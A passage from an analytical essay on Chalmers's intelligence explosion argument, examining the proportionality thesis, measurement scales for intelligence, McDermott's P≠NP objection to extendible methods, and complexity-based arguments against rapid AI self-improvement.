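In the example with points, suppose that AI₁ has 110 and the best system it can create has 115. A gain of 5 points is too small for the new system to count as AI₂. Premise 2 is therefore false, because there is no AI₂ even though nothing kept AI₁ from trying to create one. Chalmers is right that McDermott's series describes a case in which a premise fails and the inference is still valid. But an argument with a false premise is unsound, and defining AI₂ does not guarantee that such a system will exist. The dispute is now about whether the next system in the chain will exist rather than whether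 the increases add up, and that depends on the proportionality thesis. McDermott gave no reason in this objection to think that gains would actually shrink.

In a passage that *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes, the computer scientist Toby Walsh similarly argues that a system might improve itself infinitely many times while the total change in its intelligence stayed bounded. Walsh also accuses believers in the singularity of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. This is a fair challenge to the proportionality thesis. But his example is Chalmers's remark that we could soon improve a learning algorithm that had produced AI. Chalmers makes that remark in arguing for the extension premise, which does not require machines to improve themselves.

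Gains can also shrink without intelligence approaching a limit. If the first generation gains 10%, the second half of that, the third a third of that 10%, and so on, intelligence eventually exceeds any given level, but a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. Showing that intelligence has no ceiling is therefore not enough to defend the amplification premise.

### The argument without "intelligence"

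Chalmers makes the required relation precise in the version of the argument that replaces intelligence with a self-amplifying capacity, G. G(x) is the amount of that capacity system x has, always a positive number. G′(x) is the highest value of G in any system that x can create. For example, if G is programming ability, G′(x) is the ability of the best programmer x can create.

He then defines two relations between a capacity G and another capacity H, within some class of systems:

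- **Strict tracking.** Whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A system with twice as much G has at least twice as much H.
- **Loose tracking.** For every level y of H there is a level x of G such that all systems with G above x have H above y, and some such systems are possible. Enough G guarantees any amount of H, but the amount of G required may be enormous.

G is *self-amplifying* relative to us if we can create a system with more G than we have, and if G strictly tracks G′ in us and in the systems that descend from us. To derive an explosion, let AI₁ be a system we can create that has more G than we do, and let δ = G(AI₁)/G(us). Then:

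- G′(us) ≥ G(AI₁), because we can create AI₁;
- G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(us), because G strictly tracks G′;
- so G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G(AI₁).

AI₁ can therefore create an AI₂ with at least δ times as much G as AI₁. Repeating the steps gives G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(us), so G eventually exceeds any given level, absent defeaters.

Strict tracking is a much stronger condition than "better designers design better systems". Suppose that the best system a designer can create has G′ = 1.1 × √G, and that humans have G = 1. We can create a system at 1.1, which can create one at about 1.154, which can create one at about 1.182. Each system is a better designer than the one before, and there is no limit to the G of the systems that a designer could create if it had enough G itself. But the gains are 10%, 4.9%, 2.4% and so on, almost the same as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, and G only approaches 1.21, the level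 at which a designer can do no better than create its equal (1.1 × √1.21 = 1.21). Strict tracking fails here because quadrupling a designer's G only doubles its G′.

The second half of the argument concerns H, the capacity we care about. If G explodes and loosely tracks H, then H eventually passes every level too. Chalmers explains loose tracking informally as the requirement that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H, which is weaker than his formal definition. If H = 2 − 1/G, for example, every increase in G raises H, but H never reaches 2. The argument needs the formal definition, which excludes this case, because otherwise the problem of shrinking gains would return for H.

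Loose tracking doesn't determine how quickly H will rise. Chalmers gives an example in which H rises a hundredfold when G rises a thousandfold, which would take 73 generations if G grew by 10% in each. If H instead rose by one unit for each tenfold increase in G, with both starting at 1, H would take 2,392 generations to reach 100. An explosion in programming ability could then continue for a very long time before anyone saw much change in the other capacity.

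Chalmers also allows a weaker link between G and H, in which G only has to track H′, the capacity to *create* systems with H. For instance, he doubts that better designers are happier, but finds it somewhat more plausible that they can create happier systems. If they chose to do so, happiness could explode among their creations, even if those creations designed nothing themselves. G and H might also amplify each other, so that high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. Programming ability might stall on its own, for example, but keep growing when combined with good judgement about which experiments to run.

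### Reaching superintelligence soon

The induction doesn't establish how long the process takes, but the amplification premise includes the words "soon after", which Chalmers takes to mean within decades. If each generation needs two years to design the next and gains of 10% continue, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, or 98 years, which is longer than "within decades" would normally mean.

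Superintelligence takes far longer to reach if δ is a fixed difference, as in the original statement of the argument. If AI₀ has 100 points and every generation adds 10, intelligence grows linearly, and reaching 10,000 points takes 990 generations, or 1,980 years at two years per generation. The induction would still be correct at this pace.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reads Chalmers as modelling exponential growth, which fits the version with ratios. He points out that even exponential growth may be too slow for an explosion, because at 2% a year a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes almost 350 years. He accepts that the proportionality thesis, if true, would lead to an explosion if the improvements came quickly enough.

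Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains, so the later steps are likely to be quicker than the step from humans to AI+. On the simplest reading, this is a single speed-up that applies to every later generation. If AI+ systems did all the design work ten times as fast as we do, 98 years would become just under ten, but only if experiments and manufacturing sped up along with the thinking.

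If there is also a speed explosion, and the two years halve with each generation, all 49 generations would take less than four years. But the last would take about a fifth of a microsecond, which is hard to believe if it involves building or testing a system. If the time instead halves only until it reaches a minimum of one month, the whole series still takes only about seven and a half years.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that infinite growth by a finite date is impossible if this "generation time" is fixed, no matter how quickly the improvements grow. Such growth is possible even with a fixed additive δ if the generation time approaches zero fast enough. Most of what people find startling about an explosion may therefore depend on how quickly each system can produce the next, which the proportionality thesis does not address.

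Speed might also make up for some of the missing intelligence. In his reply, Chalmers imagines that AI is close to the limit of what better algorithms can achieve, but that hundreds of AI+ systems can run very fast. He describes a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years with hundreds of geniuses. If the being were made up of a similar number of systems working in parallel, each would have to run about 160 million times as fast as a person. He thinks such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog.

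This is a sensible fallback if we mainly care about how much such systems could do, but it does not support the amplification premise as Chalmers stated it, because he stipulated that extra speed does not count as extra intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, describes one practical difference between the two. If intelligence has an upper bound and humans are not far below it, people could record the activity of much faster systems, play it back in slow motion and still follow it. We could not expect to follow a system as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond a mouse. Hutter thinks it unlikely that humans are so close to the upper bound.

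### The problem of scale

All these calculations assume a scale of intelligence on which "10 points more" or "10% more" is meaningful. Chalmers admits that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one.

A series of systems might score 100, 110, 120 and 130 points, each ahead of its creator by the required 10. If the scale instead uses the base-10 logarithm of these scores, the systems have about 2.000, 2.041, 2.079 and 2.114. The gains shrink from 0.041 to 0.038 to 0.035, so premise 2 is false on this scale. Growth by a constant ratio has a similar problem. A rise from 100 to 10,000 is a hundredfold increase on the first scale, but the logarithm only doubles, from 2 to 4.

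Rescaling can also make a series that levels off appear to grow without limit. McDermott's shrinking series runs 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, and never reaches 120. If intelligence is instead measured by how many times the distance to 120 has halved, the same systems score 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, each a full unit ahead of its creator. The series now meets the requirement of a fixed δ, which it failed on the original scale. Premise 2 is then true, but premise 3 may be false, because even an infinite series never gets past 120 on the original scale. In Hutter's chess example, a program's skill, I, rises steadily towards perfect play, which counts as 1. On the scale 1/(1 − I), its skill becomes infinite when its play becomes perfect. He doubts that this would be a real explosion, because the last improvements are tiny on the original scale, which he finds more plausible.

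The problem does not affect AI+, which depends only on how a system ranks, but it does affect AI++, which must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If the mouse scores 1 and the human scores 100, the threshold for AI++ depends on what "as far" means. Measured by differences, it is 199, which takes 8 generations of 10% gains to reach. Measured by ratios, it is 10,000, which takes 49 generations.

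Chalmers answers that we should use only measures that match our intuitive ones closely enough for the conclusion to still be about intelligence far beyond the human level. This rules out contrived scales such as the one that counts halvings. It helps less in choosing between ordinary scores and their logarithms, because we are much better at ranking minds intuitively than at measuring the distances between them. We can be confident that a human is more intelligent than a dog and a dog more intelligent than a mouse without any idea whether the first gap is larger.

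Formal definitions of intelligence do not settle the matter either. Hutter discusses one that averages an agent's expected performance over all the environments it might face, with more weight on simpler ones. Every agent scores between 0 and 1, so no agent can score a hundred times as much as one that scores 0.02. He adds that a tiny lead on this scale might still determine which agent survives or controls its surroundings.

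*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) defines a machine's intelligence by the computable ordinals it knows, where ordinals are numbers that continue the counting sequence beyond infinity. A designer would presumably know its creation's code and that the creation's mathematical beliefs were true. The designer could then work out a larger ordinal than any its creation knew. The creation would therefore always be less intelligent than its designer, and the chain could not take even its first step. The result has little bearing on machine learning, because engineers can train a system without knowing that everything it concludes is true.

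Researchers who track present-day AI have the same difficulty. Epoch AI's capability index, built with the method of Ho and colleagues, has risen in roughly a straight line. Another common measure, from the research organisation METR, is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Time horizons have risen exponentially. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the two graphs as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 would be more than twice as capable as Opus 4.5.

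The essay also explains why "10% more intelligent" is hard to define. Percentage comparisons need a scale with a true zero, which is why 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Epoch AI's index has no true zero. GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on it and now scores 150, after Epoch AI changed how it set the scale, so the percentage by which GPT-5 beats an earlier model depends on which version of the index we use. If the proportionality thesis is stated in terms of ratios, it has no definite meaning on such an index.

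Chess gives an example of what a meaningful ratio of ability might look like. According to a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, computer chess ratings rose in a remarkably straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. On the Elo scale used for these ratings, a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, or odds of 64 to 36, and each extra 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Chess programs therefore improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Odds have a true zero, but it is not obvious that a program that wins a thousand times as often as it loses is a thousand times better at chess than its opponent.

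Some recent models avoid the problem by measuring the computational efficiency of AI, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power. "Twice as much work per computer" has a clear meaning. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such models describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the supply of artificial labour, rather than in intelligence. They may still give a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. In Chalmers's terms, these models take efficiency as G and do not specify which H it tracks.

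## Does P≠NP show that there are no extendible methods?

Besides his point about shrinking gains, McDermott made a more technical objection about the method that would take people from AI to AI+. In *Theorem (informal statement): There are no “extendible methods” in David Chalmers’s sense*, McDermott (2012) claims that no extendible method exists unless P=NP. Most computer scientists believe that P≠NP. If they and McDermott are both right, there are no extendible methods, and Chalmers's extension premise loses its main support.

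The title refers to extendible methods "in David Chalmers's sense", but Chalmers defined them only informally, as methods that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. To prove a theorem about them, McDermott had to supply a formal definition that made "easily" and "more intelligent" precise. A valid proof about that definition would not refute Chalmers's argument if Chalmers needs only something weaker.

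### McDermott's definition

Muehlhauser and Salamon, who reject the objection, describe McDermott's definition in a footnote to their chapter on the intelligence explosion. The account here follows their description, and the proof below is reconstructed from it, so McDermott's own may differ in its details.

On this description, a method works in steps, and each step produces a new program. The program must solve, in polynomial time, every solvable instance of some NP-complete problem up to a size limit that grows polynomially with the step number.

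Suppose the problem is satisfiability (SAT) and a formula's size is its length in bits. In the simplest case, step n yields a program that finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula of size up to n. The thousandth program does this for every satisfiable formula of up to 1,000 bits, and the series never ends.

This is a natural first attempt to make Chalmers's definition precise, because a system that solves larger problems is in some sense more capable, and many planning and design tasks are at least as hard as SAT. But a system could be far more intelligent than any human without meeting this standard, since no human can solve every 1,000-bit formula.

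### A reconstruction of the proof

Suppose that such a method exists, and that someone gives us a formula of size m. We can then do the following:

1. Run the method from step 1 to step m, which yields a program that handles size m.
2. Run that program on the formula until it finishes or reaches its time limit.
3. If it has produced a setting of the variables, check whether the setting makes the formula true. If it has not produced one that does, answer that the formula has no solution.

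The negative answer is reliable because the program finds a solution to every solvable formula of this size within its time limit.

Let c(k) be the cost of step k, and let t(m) be the time that the last program takes on a formula of size m. The total cost is

T(m) = c(1) + c(2) + … + c(m) + t(m).

If c and t are both bounded by polynomials, so is T, because a sum of m polynomially bounded terms is at most m times the largest. The procedure therefore solves SAT in polynomial time. Since SAT is NP-complete, a polynomial-time algorithm for it yields one for every problem in NP, so P=NP. If P≠NP, then, no such method exists.

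For example, suppose that step k costs k² operations and that the resulting program takes m³ operations on a formula of size m. For a formula of size 1,000, the first thousand steps cost 333,833,500 operations, and running the last program costs a billion. The total is about 1.3 billion, which a computer that performs a billion operations a second would finish in little more than a second. A formula twice as large would cost about eight times as much. By comparison, a 1,000-bit formula could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings in principle, or about 10³⁰¹, if it had one variable for each bit. (Real formulas have fewer variables, but the number of settings still grows exponentially.)

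One polynomial has to bound the running times of all the programs. A program that handles formulas only up to size 1,000 has a longest running time, so it trivially runs in polynomial time. Suppose that the nth program took mⁿ operations on a formula of size m. Each program would then run in polynomial time, but the thousandth would need 10³⁰⁰⁰ operations for a formula of size 1,000, and the proof would fail.

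### Why the cost of making each program must be bounded

Muehlhauser and Salamon's summary mentions how long the programs take to run, but not how long the method takes to make them. The proof needs a limit on both, because fast programs for each fixed size exist whether or not P=NP.

One such program uses a look-up table. For any size m, the table lists every formula up to that size, with a satisfying setting for each formula that has one. The program finds the right entry by reading the formula bit by bit and taking one of two branches at each bit. It needs about m operations to reach the entry, and a few more to print it. There is such a table for every size, so we could describe an endless series of ever more capable programs without learning anything about P and NP.

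The tables quickly become too large to make. There are about a million bit strings of length 20, about 10³⁰ of length 100 and about 10³⁰¹ of length 1,000, whereas physicists estimate that the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A polynomial limit on the method's operations rules out these tables, because a method can't write more entries than the number of operations it performs.

If step k instead took 2ᵏ operations, the first thousand steps would take about 2 × 10³⁰¹, which is no better than trying every setting. P≠NP does not rule out this method, because the procedure built from it would take exponential time. Limiting the computation allowed for the steps is fair to Chalmers, since his definition requires that people can *easily* improve the method, and an improvement that needs more resources than the universe contains is not easy.

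There may also be programs that are short and fast but extremely hard to find. P≠NP is not known to rule out a compact SAT solver for each problem size, which people could reuse indefinitely with little computation if they found it. Theorists generally doubt that such solvers exist for all sizes, but the conjecture that they don't is stronger than P≠NP. This possibility matters more for designing AI systems than for the theorem, because developers often spend a lot of resources once to produce a system that they then run many millions of times.

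### How this differs from Chalmers's notion

McDermott's definition contains at least five conditions that Chalmers's definition does not.

| | McDermott's notion | What Chalmers's extension premise needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | The program solves every solvable instance up to its size limit | The system does better overall, and may fail on some problems |
| Answers | Exact solutions | Better solutions than before, including approximate ones |
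| Size | The limit on size rises for ever | The improvements go far enough to surpass the most intelligent human |
| Method | One fixed method produces every program | People may replace one method with another |
| Running time | One polynomial bounds all the programs | The system runs fast enough to be useful |

Requiring a system to solve every instance can reverse how we would naturally rank two systems. Suppose solver A handles every formula up to size 50 and nothing larger. Solver B handles nearly all the formulas engineers encounter, including some with a million variables, but fails on one contrived formula of size 40. McDermott's standard ranks A higher, although almost anyone with a practical problem would choose B.

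Computers already solve many large instances of NP-hard problems. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against complexity-based objections to powerful AI, points out that people routinely use SAT solvers in computer security and to check software, and that researchers have solved travelling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities. These successes are compatible with P≠NP, which concerns the worst instances. Even *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), which presents complexity as a possible limit on AI, accepts that much of AI uses rules of thumb to solve problems that are intractable in the worst case.

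Accepting approximate answers also helps. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, for which researchers had found a route by 2007 that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. On a 10,000-kilometre journey, that would add less than five kilometres. A system can be better at designing delivery routes, computer chips or learning algorithms without finding the best possible ones.

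*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) draws a more modest conclusion from P≠NP, that some problems will always be only approximately solvable and that better solutions to them will come from more hardware rather than greater intelligence. The claim about hardware doesn't follow. Inventing a better rule of thumb for finding tours clearly takes intelligence, and it would let the same computer produce shorter tours.

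Polynomial time is also an imperfect guide to what is practical. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ operations is polynomial, but it needs 10¹⁰⁰ operations for an input of size 10. An algorithm that takes 1.01ⁿ operations is exponential, but it needs only about 21,000 for an input of size 1,000, though about 10⁴³ for size 10,000. A system could therefore become much more useful by switching to an algorithm in a worse complexity class, if its inputs are not too large.

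The difference between one fixed method and many is not enough for Chalmers to avoid the theorem. He expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods, and contrasts "hill-climbing", which improves a single method, with "hill-leaping", which would take designers to quite different kinds of system. But if a computer could simulate the researchers and machines that invent the methods with only polynomial overhead, the whole succession of methods would count as one large method, and the reconstructed proof would apply to it. If P≠NP, even an entire civilisation of such researchers and machines could not keep producing complete SAT solvers of the sort McDermott's definition requires. Chalmers therefore needs at least one of the other differences, and the most decisive is that his premise requires only a finite amount of improvement.

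### Any finite run of improvements is compatible with P≠NP

Because P≠NP concerns only growth without limit, it doesn't tell us the size at which any particular problem becomes too hard. Suppose that a SAT solver takes

n³ + 2^(n − 1,000,000)

operations on a formula of size n. This running time is exponential, so the solver's existence would be consistent with P≠NP. Yet for every formula up to size 1,000,000 the second term is at most 1, and the solver behaves as if it took n³ operations. Two hundred bits later, the second term alone is about 10⁶⁰.

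Suppose the first million steps of a method produce programs that handle formulas up to size 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000,000, where each program takes about n³ operations and each step takes n². To someone who had seen only these steps, the method would look exactly like the one that the theorem rules out. It would still be compatible with P≠NP, because the theorem applies only to a series that continues for ever, and this one could end, or start to need exponentially many operations, at the next step. The same is true after any finite number of steps.

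There is no evidence that a SAT solver this good exists. The example shows only that P≠NP alone does not rule one out, and Chalmers's argument requires much less. His extension premise requires only enough improvements to take a method from producing AI to producing AI+, and his argument for the amplification premise lets us stop after 100 generations if that is enough to reach superintelligence.

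P≠NP doesn't even rule out endless improvement, provided the improvement is slow enough. For example, a method's nth program could try up to n settings of the variables, and so handle every formula with at most log₂ n variables. The method would handle 10 variables at step 1,024 and 20 at step 1,048,576. Each step takes little computation, but each extra variable doubles the number of steps needed. The method fails McDermott's definition because the size it can handle grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But it improves without limit whether or not P=NP, which makes it extendible in the strongest of the senses distinguished earlier.

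A method this slow would be useless for an intelligence explosion. If McDermott's theorem is relevant to Chalmers's argument, it concerns how fast a certain kind of problem-solving can improve, which matters to Chalmers only up to superintelligence. To show that complexity stops progress before that point, a critic would need a lower bound for problems of particular sizes, such as a proof that solving every 1,000-bit formula takes at least 10⁴⁰ operations. The critic would also need to show that surpassing humans requires solving all those formulas, which is implausible because no human can do so.

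### Could a weaker definition save the objection?

A defender of McDermott might relax the definition to fit Chalmers's argument better and then try to prove the theorem again. This is difficult because the proof uses almost every condition in the definition.

If the size has an upper limit, the new definition has nothing to do with P≠NP, for the reasons above. If the programs need to solve only most instances, running them no longer gives an algorithm that always works, so we can't conclude that P=NP. P≠NP is not known to imply that NP problems are hard on typical instances. A theorem about typical instances would therefore need an assumption about their difficulty that is stronger than P≠NP, and it would apply only to the distribution of instances that the assumption describes.

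More of McDermott's proof holds if the programs are allowed to give approximate answers. It would still work for the problems on which P≠NP rules out any fast method that guarantees a good approximation, provided that the programs had to meet that guarantee on every instance. But a more intelligent system doesn't have to offer a guarantee. It can find better approximations most of the time, even if no one can prove in advance how good they will be.

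A proof that intelligence requires complete solutions to an NP-complete problem would help the objection most. Chalmers makes a related point in his reply to the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that no ordinary computer could create a machine that surpasses the limits of ordinary computation. Mice, apes, most people and Einstein, Chalmers says, could all belong to the same computational class despite enormous differences in intelligence. Systems that face the same complexity limits can also differ in ability. A world champion beats a weak chess player, for example, even though neither has a fast method of perfect play on boards of every size.

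### The replies to McDermott

Chalmers reports that McDermott raised his doubts about extendible methods as an objection to the amplification premise, which McDermott assumed relies on them. Chalmers answers that the amplification premise doesn't use extendible methods, and that the extension premise needs only a finite amount of extension.

Both answers seem right as far as the theorem is concerned. McDermott also appears to mostly accept the conclusion of the extension premise, because Chalmers notes that he allows for hundreds of AI+ systems. If McDermott accepts that people could build them, he can't use the theorem to show that progress must stop at human-level AI. He can still ask whether our methods are extendible *enough*, but P≠NP doesn't help to answer that.

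Muehlhauser and Salamon reply more directly to the formal definition. They agree with McDermott that P≠NP is probably true, but say that an intelligence explosion doesn't require extendible methods in his sense. As they use the term, an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Such a program can fail on some instances of SAT and eventually stop improving.

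Their reply removes the theorem as an obstacle, but it gives no reason to think that a program will improve itself enough to vastly outperform humans. They argue for that separately. This requirement is weaker than McDermott's because it involves neither an endless series nor a perfect solver, but meeting it would still be an extraordinary achievement.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a similar view. In a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he says that robots wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time to defeat humanity. They would only need to outsmart us, using imperfect rules of thumb that are still better than the ones evolution gave us. He adds that P≠NP would limit all classical digital computation and might plausibly limit brains just as much, so it is irrelevant to how humans and machines differ.

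In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues that complexity theory offers new perspectives on strong AI, the problem of induction and several other philosophical questions. But he objects to inferring from P≠NP that there is a limit on how far machines can surpass us.

McDermott may have accepted the reply. In an online discussion, Muehlhauser wrote that he had sent Muehlhauser and Salamon's paragraph to McDermott, who said he agreed with it. When another participant asked whether he meant Chalmers, Muehlhauser confirmed that he meant McDermott. This is second-hand evidence, and Muehlhauser co-wrote the paragraph. If the report is accurate, McDermott conceded that an explosion doesn't require his kind of extendible method, though he could still have believed that the theorem was correct.

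The agreement also covered only this argument. When a participant asked whether the paragraph fully rebutted McDermott's paper, Muehlhauser said it didn't and called Chalmers's reply adequate.

Muehlhauser and Salamon report that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed a faulty draft of McDermott's response to Chalmers because of a misunderstanding between him and the editors, and they recommend reading the corrected version that he put on his website. Mistakes in the printed article may therefore not be in the argument McDermott meant to publish.

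### What if someone settles P versus NP?

In late 2026, AI companies announced results that made an answer to the question seem closer. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs of VP≠VNP on 23 November. This algebraic counterpart of P≠NP, formulated by Leslie Valiant in 1979, is the hypothesis that some easily defined polynomials cannot be computed efficiently with arithmetic operations. The usual example compares the determinant and the permanent, two similar-looking quantities calculated from a table of numbers. Computers can calculate the determinant efficiently, but nobody knows an efficient general method for the permanent.

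A proof of VP≠VNP is not a proof of P≠NP. Both companies also published their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, and Anthropic's passed an external check by three separately written programs. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that no human mathematician had yet reviewed its work. Varun Kanade, of the University of Oxford, thought the results might bring researchers closer to settling P versus NP, but that they would probably need new approaches. Aaronson said that for the first time he felt a proof of P≠NP might not be far away.

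If someone proves P≠NP, the reconstructed theorem will no longer depend on a conjecture, and we will know that no method meets McDermott's definition with polynomial running times. The extension premise will be as plausible as before, because it never required such a method.

The announcements also give a possible example of what Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind. The question "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most n symbols?" belongs to NP, because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly even when finding one is hard. For standard formal systems it is also NP-complete. If the proofs of VP≠VNP are correct, AI systems solved an instance of this problem that human researchers had failed to solve for 47 years. One such success wouldn't make a system more intelligent than every human, but it would show how a machine could surpass people at an NP-complete problem without a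 method that solves every instance in polynomial time.

Another claim made P=NP look slightly less unlikely. Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* relays a summary by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each bracket contains at most three terms. The algorithm, reportedly found by an AI system, would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P≠NP. Running time might then grow like 2^√n instead of 2ⁿ, for example. For n = 10,000, that would reduce 10³⁰¹⁰ operations to about 10³⁰, but the growth would still not be polynomial. In this account, the computer scientist Ryan Williams, who was organising a review of the claim, said that researchers should now give more weight to P=NP, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still thought P=NP was probably false. A machine-written summary in a personal newsletter is weak evidence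 for any of this. RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie*, written after the announcements of late November, still gives P≠NP as the dominant view among computer scientists.

If P=NP, though, a single polynomial-time algorithm would solve SAT at every size. A "method" that returned this algorithm at every step would meet McDermott's definition, as Muehlhauser and Salamon describe it, since each program would solve every instance up to the required size in polynomial time. But nothing would improve from one step to the next, and if the algorithm took n¹⁰⁰ operations, nobody could use it even on a formula of size 10. P=NP would therefore give us extendible methods in McDermott's sense without giving us any in Chalmers's.

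## Could computational complexity block an explosion in another way?

McDermott's theorem misses Chalmers's argument because it covers only methods that give perfect solutions at every size. A critic can drop the theorem and make a looser case, that the problems that matter get harder so quickly that extra intelligence hardly helps. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen reconstructs this argument in order to reject it. It has eight steps:

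1. Most of the tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) or worse.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that became the best agent would make little difference in the long run.
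7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. So AI will make little difference.

This argument is about the effects of AI, whereas Chalmers's amplification premise is about whether AI+ will create AI++. To turn it into an objection to an explosion, the critic has to apply the first three steps to the task of designing AI systems and conclude that a more intelligent designer produces only a slightly better design.

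### What a thousandfold more computing buys

Suppose that a computer can just about solve problems of size 100 in the time available, and that its owner then gets a thousand times as much computing power. The size it can now handle depends on how the cost grows with size n:

| Cost | Approximate size after a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| n | 100,000 |
| n² | 3,162 |
| n³ | 1,000 |
| 1.01ⁿ | 794 |
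| 1.1ⁿ | 172 |
| 2ⁿ | 110 |

If solving a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ operations, each thousandfold increase in computing power adds only about 10 to the largest n that can be solved in a given time. If all important tasks were like this and everyone used the same algorithm, steps 2 and 3 would be right.

Gwern replies that complexity classes ignore constant factors, and that careful programming and specialised chips can speed up the same algorithm by several orders of magnitude. He thinks this is often enough to double the size of the problems an agent can solve, or even increase it tenfold. That is true if the computing required grows as n³, and nearly true if it grows as 1.01ⁿ. But if it grows as 2ⁿ, going from size 100 to size 200 takes about 10³⁰ times as much computing, which better chips will not provide. Like his point about extra hardware, this reply works well against moderate growth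 but badly against the steep growth that the critic has in mind.

Better algorithms help much more. If someone replaces a 2ⁿ algorithm with a 1.1ⁿ algorithm, the original computer can handle problems of size 727 instead of 100. The new algorithm is still exponential, so P≠NP does not rule it out.

Mathematicians have made improvements of this kind in factoring, a problem in NP that nobody has shown to be NP-complete. In his essay for philosophers, Aaronson writes that factoring an n-digit number takes roughly 2ⁿ operations by trial division, and roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n by the fastest known method. Squaring the number of operations therefore doubles the number of digits one can handle with trial division, and multiplies it by eight with the fastest method.

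Step 3 therefore assumes that more intelligent agents use the same algorithms as less intelligent ones, only with more computing power. This is an odd assumption, since finding better algorithms is one of the main things we expect a more intelligent system to do.

### Are the important tasks that hard?

The 2ⁿ formula can greatly overestimate the computation needed to solve a problem. The record for solving the travelling salesman problem exactly is 85,900 cities. If the computation required had grown like 2ⁿ, going from 100 cities to 85,900 would have taken about 8,600 successive thousandfold increases in computing power. Researchers reached 85,900 with algorithms that exploit the structure of the instances they were given.

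Planning problems are another example. One way to find a plan is to translate the problem into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver. Gwern quotes results from the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen, whose planner solved a satellite-scheduling problem with 19.89 million variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. The number of possible settings of those variables has about six million digits. The planner never had to undo a choice, which suggests that the instance was easy for its size.

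Agents can also change the problem. A warehouse robot might be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owners can put barcodes on the floor so that it always knows where it is. The general problem of navigation stays just as hard, but the robot no longer has to solve it.

These examples might suggest that NP-hardness never matters in practice, which is wrong. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, a survey of the problem, accepts that people can often find good enough solutions to hard problems, but points out that the whole of cryptography depends on cases where they can't. Each extra bit in a well-designed key doubles the work of guessing it, so ten more bits cancel a thousandfold advantage in computing power. Even a superintelligence might be unable to break such a cipher by search. (It might still read the message. Gwern lists ways in which the US National Security Agency got round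 encryption without breaking it, such as stealing keys and tampering with hardware in the post.)

Aaronson also suspects that our experience is biased, because we don't attempt searches we know are hopeless. Nobody uses brute force to search all proofs of up to a billion lines for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, or to find a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia. Both are NP search problems. Aaronson notes that the Wikipedia program might need to encode many principles of human intelligence. If we count only the problems people work on, we will overestimate how often heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work) succeed.

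Designing AI seems more like planning a delivery route than like cryptography. Cryptographers deliberately choose problems without any structure that an attacker could exploit. Nobody chose the problem of designing minds in this way, and evolution has already solved one version of it. Aaronson observes in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that asking for *optimal* solutions often leads us to the hard instances. Finding the best possible AI design could therefore be hopeless, but AI developers don't need the best design. Training neural networks is on Gwern's list of hard tasks, and developers get round this by accepting networks that work well without knowing whether better ones exist.

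In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Roman Yampolskiy suggests that creating self-improving software is probably NP-complete. His reason is that Conitzer and Sandholm proved this of a simpler problem, dividing thinking time among several tasks. Even if he is right, NP-completeness concerns the worst cases of a general problem, not how hard it is to improve a given system by 10%.

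### Can small advantages matter?

The argument's later steps, which go from slightly better performance to small consequences, are easier to reject. In chess, a modest advantage on each move adds up to near-certain victory. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. Komodo's expected score against Carlsen would be 94% per game. If we ignore draws and treat this as its chance of winning, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

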